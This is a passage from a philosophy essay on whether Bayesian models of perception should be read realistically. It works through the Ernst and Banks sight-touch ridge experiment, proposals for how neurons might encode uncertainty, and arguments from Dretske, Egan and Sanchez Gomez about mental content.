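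Hochstein accepts that evidence could favour one interpretation over another if they made different predictions. Whether the map is literal could be tested this way. In Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's thought experiment, a rat gets worse at finding food as its map fits the maze less well, and someone who uses "map" only as a metaphor has no reason to expect this. A test that would decide between Bechtel and Egan is harder to think of, because they can agree about what the cells respond to and what they cause, and still disagree about whether the cells have contents of their own.

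## What a representational explanation may claim on each view

The explanations that each view allows are easiest to compare when a simple formula predicts people's behaviour. For example, if you look at a ridge while gripping it between finger and thumb, your eyes and hand each provide an estimate of its height, and your judgement combines the two.

### Weighting sight and touch

Both estimates are noisy, so if you judged the same ridge many times, the estimates from each sense would scatter. Variance measures the scatter. Suppose that both senses are right on average and that their errors are independent. Call the estimate from sight v, with variance σᵥ², and the estimate from touch t, with variance σₜ². If sight gets weight w and touch gets the rest, the combined estimate is wv + (1 − w)t, and its variance is:

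w²σᵥ² + (1 − w)²σₜ²

To make this as small as possible, we set its derivative with respect to w to zero, so that 2wσᵥ² − 2(1 − w)σₜ² = 0. This gives:

w = σₜ² / (σᵥ² + σₜ²)

The noisier touch is, the more weight sight gets. If sight has variance 1 and touch has variance 4, the weights are 4/5 = 0.8 for sight and 0.2 for touch. The combined variance is 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8, which is lower than for either sense alone. A plain average would have a variance of 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 4 = 1.25, which is higher than for sight alone.

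Bayes' rule gives the same weights if every height is equally probable beforehand and the errors follow a bell curve. Researchers therefore call people who use these weights "Bayesian observers".

### The ridge experiment

In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested whether people combine sight and touch in this way. *Bayes in the Brain. On Bayesian Modelling in Neuroscience* (Colombo and Seriès 2012) uses the experiment as its main case because two leading defenders of the Bayesian brain had called this kind of result perhaps the most persuasive evidence for their view.

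Four people judged which of two virtual ridges was taller. Each ridge appeared for one second. They saw an image made of dots in a mirror while mechanical devices pushed back on their finger and thumb as a real ridge would. The experimenters varied the reliability of sight by scattering the depths of the dots, using four levels of this noise.

They first measured the smallest difference in height that people could reliably detect with each sense alone. For touch it was about 8.5% of the ridge's height. For sight it rose from 4% with the clearest image to 20% with the noisiest. Variance is proportional to the square of these thresholds, so the formula predicts that sight should get a weight of 0.085² / (0.04² + 0.085²), or about 0.82, with the clearest image and only about 0.15 with the noisiest.

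People then used both senses at once. One of the two ridges often looked up to 6 mm taller or shorter than it felt, though nobody noticed. The experimenters worked out the weights by finding which ordinary ridge seemed equally tall. For instance, if a ridge that looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall seems as tall as an ordinary 56.8 mm ridge, sight has a weight of (56.8 − 52) / (58 − 52) = 0.8.

The weights and the thresholds for the two senses together were close to the predictions at every level of noise. Helbig and Ernst (2007), in *Optimal integration of shape information from vision and touch*, later extended the result from size to shape. In the ridge experiment, the noise changed at random from trial to trial and participants got no feedback on their answers. Whatever sets the weights must therefore adjust them within about a second.

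### What the fit licenses

Realists about Bayesian models take results like this to show that the brain represents how uncertain each sense is. In 2006, Wei Ji Ma and colleagues published a model of how it might do so. In a simplified version, each neuron prefers a certain height, and each spike counts as a vote for that height. Suppose the visual neurons fire 40 spikes, whose votes average 58 mm, and the touch neurons fire 10, whose votes average 52 mm. A third group that pools the spikes gets 50 votes with an average of (40 × 58 + 10 × 52) / 50 = 56.8 mm. An average of 40 votes has a quarter of the variance of an average of 10, so pooling gives each sense the weight that the formula requires.

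No neuron in this example calculates a variance or a weight. *Single trial Bayesian inference by population vector readout* describes a related model of how barn owls locate sounds, in which a simple readout of a population of neurons can match a Bayesian estimate. A realist will say that the number of visual spikes represents the reliability of sight, while a non-realist might say that the brain just adds up spikes.

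Colombo and Seriès argue that we should, for now, be instrumentalists about Bayesian models of perception. On their view, these models help predict and organise data about people's performance but don't describe how the brain achieves it. They give two reasons. First, experiments like the one on ridges compare people's judgements with those of an ideal observer, without investigating the steps in between. Second, researchers usually choose a model's assumptions for mathematical convenience. They often assume, for example, that the penalty for an error rises with the square of its size, although one experiment on movement found that people penalise large errors less steeply than that.

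The second reason has little force in this case. When the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the exact penalty for error doesn't matter as long as it rises equally on both sides, because the best estimate is always the middle of the curve. The first reason is better, because different procedures could produce the same judgements. Colombo and Seriès cite Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian, who point out that an observer could learn by trial and error which weights work in which situations and store them in a look-up table. The participants got no feedback, so they couldn't have built such a table during the experiment, but they may have already learned from a lifetime of looking at and handling things how far to trust images like those in the experiment.

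Maloney and Mamassian propose a way to tell whether people keep track of each sense's reliability or only store the weights they have practised. Suppose people practise combining a sharp image (variance 1) with touch through a thick glove (variance 16), and a blurred image (variance 9) with touch by a bare hand (variance 4). The best weights for sight are about 0.94 and 0.31. They then combine the sharp image with touch by a bare hand for the first time. Someone who has kept track of each sense's reliability separately can immediately give sight its best weight, 0.8, whereas a table of the two practised weights has no entry for this combination. Researchers had seldom run such tests when Colombo and Seriès were writing.

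Zednik and Jäkel (2014) suggest in *How does Bayesian reverse-engineering work?* that Bayesian models can guide research even if neither reading is correct. For example, researchers modelling how people categorize things borrowed algorithms from artificial intelligence that approximate the Bayesian answer without storing a full probability distribution. The Bayesian model helped them choose which algorithms to test, even though the algorithms didn't copy its structure.

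### What to look for in the brain

According to *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (Haefner, Savin and colleagues, 2024), neural activity represents probabilities only if patterns of activity map to probabilities and later processing follows the rules of probability under that mapping. The mapping alone is not enough, for the same reason that decoding a feature doesn't show that the brain uses it. In the example with votes, the second condition requires the third group of neurons to treat 40 spikes as better evidence than 10.

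Haefner and colleagues compare three proposals about how the brain might do this:

| Proposed code | What changes when sight becomes more reliable | How the brain combines sight and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic population code | In simple versions, the visual neurons fire more | It adds their activity |
| Distributed distributional code | Fewer of the visual neurons are active | It multiplies the activity of pairs of neurons and adds up the results |
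| Neural sampling code | The activity fluctuates less | Groups of neurons influence one another until their fluctuations reflect both senses |

These proposals are hard to test against each other because their predictions also depend on what the brain assumes about the world. If a prediction fails, a researcher can blame the assumption instead of the code.

It is also hard to show that a neural state represents uncertainty at all. In *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022) point out that uncertainty belongs to the observer's beliefs, not the scene. A cell that fires less when an image is noisy might just be responding to the noise. The best test is to show the same image repeatedly. Neural activity still varies, so researchers can check whether the uncertainty they decode from each response predicts what the observer does.

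Several studies have found such a connection. In monkeys, uncertainty decoded from the primary visual cortex helped account for decisions in a task that required them to consider uncertainty. In people, uncertainty decoded from brain scans correlated with how much their judgements of a pattern's orientation varied and, in another study, with how uncertain they said they were. Zhou, Curtis and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic working memory representations in human cortex guide behavior*, asked people for several reports of a remembered direction of motion on each trial. The spread of these reports was sometimes lopsided, and its shape matched that of the distribution decoded from the cortex. This counts against the idea that the brain stores only a single best guess.

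Haefner and colleagues conclude that findings of the earlier kind support the claim that the brain represents probabilities but don't favour any particular code. These findings are also correlational, and Walker and colleagues warn that another factor in the brain, such as attention, could affect both the decoded uncertainty and the behaviour.

A more decisive experiment would change the signal directly. If researchers reduced the visual neurons' 40 spikes to 20 without changing which height they favoured, the weight of sight should drop from 0.8 to 20/30, or about 0.67, and the judgement should move from 56.8 mm to 56 mm. If the brain instead used a look-up table based on the image's appearance, the weight would stay at 0.8. Colombo and Seriès would accept such evidence, since they expect Bayesian models to deserve a realist reading if the models come to predict features of the neural mechanism.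 But Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, still thought realism was unwarranted, partly because Bayesian theories are no simpler or more unifying than their rivals.

### Realism about a black box

The formula relates what people see and feel to what they judge, and leaves out everything in between. This can make it look like a mere instrument. Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, argue that this confuses two distinctions. A model can treat the brain as a black box or describe a mechanism inside it, and in either case one can be a realist or an instrumentalist about the model:

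| | Realist | Instrumentalist |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | People really do weight each sense by its reliability, and this explains their judgements | The formula predicts people's judgements |
| Mechanism | Some brain states track the reliability of each sense and set its weight | It is useful to talk as if there were such states |

Williams and Drayson trace the confusion partly to the assumption that only mechanisms explain. Biologists have a counterexample, because they can explain why some cicadas emerge every 17 years without describing the insect's internal clock. They note that cycles with a prime number of years seldom coincide with the cycles of other species. A 17-year cicada meets a predator that peaks every four years only once in 68 years, whereas a 16-year cicada could meet it every time.

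Realists don't have to find neurons that explicitly encode probabilities, though some people assume they do. Williams and Drayson mention Orlandi's suggestion that one can be a fairly robust realist about Bayesian models of perception while thinking that the brain contains only biases, not representations.

Williams and Drayson are right that the distinctions are independent. Colombo and Seriès define a realist as someone who thinks good models pick out the organised parts of a system, which rules out realism about a black box by definition. But realism about the black box is a claim about how people judge, so it doesn't support realism about neural representations, which requires vehicles in the brain. Given Orlandi's suggestion, even realism about the mechanism may not be enough to support it.

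### Explaining success by true content

Suppose that the experiment with 20 spikes works, so we know that the number of visual spikes sets the weight of sight. The parties could then explain a good judgement as follows:

- A realist may say that the person judged well because their brain represented the reliability of each sense correctly.
- Egan may say that the spikes are real vehicles, that more of them normally go with more reliable sight, and that pooling them gives the best estimate. Saying that they represent reliability is a gloss on this explanation.
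- An eliminativist may give the same explanation without the gloss.
- A fictionalist may find it useful to pretend that the spikes represent reliability but, if Sprevak is right that fictions can't explain, may not offer this as the reason for the good judgement.
- An instrumentalist may use the formula to predict the next judgement and leave it there.

Only the realist appeals to the truth of a content. The argument for doing so goes roughly like this:

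1. People tend to succeed when their internal estimates match the world and to fail when they do not.
2. The best explanation of this pattern is that the estimates have contents, which are true in the first case and false in the second.
3. We should believe in whatever our best explanations require.
4. So the estimates have contents.

Suppose a brain state makes someone choose a box 60 mm deep for an ornament. The lid closes if the ornament is 58 mm tall, but not if it is 65 mm tall. The brain state and the arm movement might be the same in both cases, so they can't explain why the lid closes in only one. The realist says that the state represents the ornament as about 58 mm tall, which is true in the first case and false in the second.

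### Whether only the vehicle causes anything

Many philosophers object that content has no effects. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have shattered whatever they meant. Fred Dretske used this example to show that something with a meaning can have effects that are not due to its meaning. Likewise, the 40 visual spikes would have had the same effect on the next neurons if they had meant something else, or nothing.

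This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that the content moves the arm. It is less serious for the argument from success, because whether the lid closes depends on more than what happens inside the head, as does whether Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's rat finds food.

Dretske also tried to give content a role in explaining the movement itself. Pressing a doorbell triggers the ring, but to explain why the button rings a bell instead of turning on a light, we have to mention how an electrician wired it. Similarly, the spikes trigger the judgement, while learning explains why spikes from the eyes have the influence they do. Those spikes acquired their influence because they had been a good guide to the size of things.

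In Dretske's answer, meaning is part of how the behaviour came about. But a regular correlation between certain spikes and certain sizes shaped the wiring, and it is not obvious that we need to add that the spikes were *true* of anything.

### Replacing content with indication

The deflationist Sanchez Gomez takes up this point in *Deflationist Cognitive Science*. She develops ideas from Egan and the philosopher Hartry Field into a strategy for replacing claims about truth with claims about indication, meaning what a state reliably occurs with. She argues that this undermines the standard argument for realism. We might explain the choice of box by saying that your brain state normally occurs when you are looking at something about 58 mm tall, and that it leads you to choose a box that fits something that size. This ornament was 65 mm tall, so the lid didn't close. The explanation seems complete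 without mentioning truth or falsity.

But indication is not enough when people make the same mistake every time. According to *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference*, people take into account their uncertainty about where and when a sound occurred, but underestimate it. Suppose the brain did the same with touch and treated its variance as 1 when it was 4. Sight and touch would each get a weight of 0.5, and the combined estimate would have a variance of 1.25, higher than for sight alone. The brain state that sets the weight of touch would occur whenever touch had a variance of 4, so if we considered only what the state reliably goes with, we would say it indicates a variance of 4 and miss the mistake.

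A deflationist can repair the explanation by adding that the brain uses this state in a way that would suit a variance of 1. That accounts for the poor judgements, still without mentioning truth. But the explanation now includes both what the state correlates with and the condition under which its use would succeed. Defenders of teleosemantics such as Millikan base content on much the same facts. The argument from success therefore gives us reason to accept those facts, but it doesn't show that content is anything more than them.

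Sanchez Gomez thinks realists have a better argument. It draws on resource-rational analysis, an approach that models people as making the best use of limited time and computing power. She argues that deflationists can't paraphrase this argument away so easily, but acknowledges that it relies on a potentially controversial assumption about how reliability is connected to learning.

### Would success be a miracle?

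Realists can also argue from the success of the theory rather than that of the person. Zednik and Jäkel describe a version of Putnam's miracle argument, according to which the predictive success of Bayesian models would be a remarkable coincidence if nothing in the brain corresponded to their probabilities.

This argument applies well to the ridge experiment. The formula predicted the weights at four levels of noise from measurements of each sense alone, so the experimenters didn't have to adjust it to fit. Its success is very unlikely to have been luck, but a look-up table or the pooling of spikes would also explain it. The argument therefore gives us reason to believe that something in the brain makes the weights follow the reliability of the senses, but we can't tell from it what that something is.

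Researchers who study artificial neural networks similarly infer hidden causes from behaviour. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare the features in a network's computations to subatomic particles, since both are unseen things that researchers have to posit to explain what they see.

The best-known objection comes from the history of science. In 1981, the philosopher Larry Laudan listed once-successful theories that posited things we no longer believe in. One was the theory that light is a wave in the ether, a substance that supposedly fills all of space. Around 1818, Augustin Fresnel's version of this theory turned out to imply that a bright spot would appear in the middle of a small disc's shadow. An experiment confirmed this unexpected prediction, but physicists later gave up the ether.

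Realists usually reply that the predictions came from Fresnel's mathematics of waves, which physicists kept, and not from the ether. On this reply, a theory's success supports only the parts that helped produce it. Colombo and Seriès quote a similar caution from Hodgkin and Huxley, who said that the success of their equations for the action potential was no evidence for the mechanism they had in mind.

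The Bayesian theory's predictions about ridges came from the variances, the weights and the rule for adding the estimates. The claim that a brain state is *about* the ridge's height may seem to have played no part in them, just as the ether played no part in predicting the bright spot.

A realist can answer that the formula makes sense only if both senses estimate the same thing, since averaging an estimate of a ridge's height with an estimate of its width would be pointless. The derivation also assumed that both senses are right on average, and only something with a content can be right. But Egan can replace these assumptions with the fact that both signals normally vary with the height of the same object, plus a scale that assigns each signal a number of millimetres, and the mathematics works in the same way. So the formula's success is good evidence that some neural states track the reliability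 of the senses and control how much each one counts, but much weaker evidence that these states also have contents.
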